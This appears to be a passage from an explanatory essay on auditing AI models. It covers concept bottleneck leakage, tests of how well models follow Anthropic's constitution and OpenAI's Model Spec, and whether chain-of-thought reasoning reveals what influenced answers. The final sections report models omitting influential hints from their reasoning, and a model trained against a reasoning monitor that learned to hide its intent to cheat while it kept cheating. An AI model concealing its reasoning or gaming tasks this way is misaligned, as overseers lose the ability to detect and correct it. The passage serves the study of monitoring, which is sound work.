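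Some models also connect the second stage directly to the input. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that removing this bypass can make predictions much worse, presumably because a list of named concepts seldom covers everything relevant. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to turn every score into a yes or no before the second stage uses it. This leaves much less room for hidden information, although *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that weaker leakage can remain.

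A concept bottleneck keeps the benefit of declarative knowledge if the label is predicted only from the concept scores and each score carries only the information its name describes. An inspector can then predict the label from the scores, provided the second stage, which turns scores into a label, is simple enough to follow. The first stage, which produces the scores, is still an ordinary neural network, so nobody can read how it classified a person as young.

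### Written rules of conduct

AI companies also write down how their models should behave. The two most detailed documents of this kind are Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, and it absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people. OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority. Nobody can override the highest ones, but developers and users can change many of the defaults. OpenAI also wants its models to follow an instruction's intent as well as its wording.

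Anthropic gives reasons for much of its guidance, and Clancey found such reasons missing from MYCIN. Anthropic hopes that a model trained on reasons will handle situations nobody foresaw, much as a doctor who understands the reason for the tetracycline rule can.

These documents affect a model mostly through training. If Anthropic changed a sentence of the constitution today, an already trained model would behave as before unless someone also put the new text in its instructions. It is also hard to check how the text affects the weights, because training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

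Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested how well models follow Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. They extracted individual obligations from each document and wrote four tests for each obligation, ranging from a direct request to an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. A language model judged the responses. On the obligations that each document presents as hard constraints, Claude Haiku failed none of 88 constitution tests, and Claude Sonnet failed 3 of 87. OpenAI's GPT-4o failed 58 of 160 Model Spec tests (36%), while the two Claude models failed about 19%.

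The failure rates depend on the judge. When two other language models judged a sample of the responses, GPT-4o's failure rate was 22.5% with one and 42.5% with the other. The extracted rules had also lost some qualifications, which would make the failure rates too high. GPT-4o came out sixteen months before that version of the Model Spec, so Rhodes and Singer ran a smaller set of the tests on GPT-5.5, which came out after it. GPT-5.5 failed 32% of the hard-constraint tests, while GPT-4o failed 42% and the Claude models 22% and 23%.

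If the text governed behaviour, each model should follow its own developer's document better than other models do. GPT-4o scored 12.3 percentage points higher on Anthropic's constitution than on OpenAI's Model Spec. Llama 3.1 8B also scored higher on the constitution, although its developer, Meta, wrote neither document, so the constitution's rules were apparently easier to satisfy. Once Rhodes and Singer allowed for this, they found no clear sign that any model followed its own developer's document better. The two companies may want much the same behaviour, in which case the effect of either text would be hard to detect. Even so, a model's good compliance with a document is weak evidence that the document caused it.

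*SpecEval* (2025) used companies' own models as judges and found a gap of nearly 20% between companies in how consistently their models met the companies' guidelines.

Such tests cover rules better than judgment. Rhodes and Singer kept only obligations that a model could clearly obey or break in one response. An expert reviewed a sample of the passages they had rejected from the two companies' documents and found that more than half did set requirements for the model, often by describing how it behaves without stating a rule. The figures are therefore least informative about a model's judgment in new situations, which is what Anthropic cares about most.

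A document of this kind works more like a specification than a knowledge base. It remains useful to an auditor if its statements are specific enough for different judges to agree on whether a response violates them, and if someone tests the model against them. Passing these tests is evidence of how the model will behave in similar situations, but nobody can prove from the document what the model will do.

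### Reasoning that a model writes out

In the addition example, the model described carrying the 1 only after it had found the sum another way. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer, because the model takes its own earlier words as input for each new one, but the answer can also depend on things the reasoning leaves out.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, the hint was a claim that a Stanford professor thinks a certain answer is correct. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen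 and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

More recent experiments separate the reasoning from the final answer, and in some models the two differ greatly. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports how often three of them mentioned a hint in each place:

| Model | In the reasoning | In the final answer |
|---|---|---|
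| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 models with six kinds of misleading hint and examined 10,506 responses that matched the hint. In 55.4% of them, either the reasoning or the final answer acknowledged the hint, but not both. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Some of the responses may have been mistakes that the model would have made without the hint. Even so, an auditor who saw only the final answers would miss a great deal, and some companies show users only a summary of the reasoning.

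Checking whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint is an imperfect way to measure whether the reasoning is honest. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can accurately reflect how a model reached its answer without mentioning the hint. A model can also mention a hint in a final check even though the hint played no part in its reasoning.

*Thought Branches* (2025) tests more directly what changes a model's answer, by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and comparing the resulting answers. If answers shift towards the hint after a particular sentence, that sentence probably passed on the hint's influence, whether or not it mentions the hint. A gradual shift over many sentences would suggest a bias that no single sentence reveals.

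Written reasoning may be useful for monitoring even though it is incomplete. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues argue that a model has to write down intermediate results when a task needs more steps than it can carry out internally. A hint can change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question without the model mentioning it, but a model planning a long and complicated attack would probably have to write parts of the plan where a monitor could read them. As models improve, they may be able to do more tasks without writing anything down, which could weaken this protection.

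Developers can also remove this benefit through training. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught much more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. When they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and often went on cheating. Written reasoning therefore remains useful to an inspector when the model needs the written steps to do the task and its developers have not trained it to make those steps look innocent.
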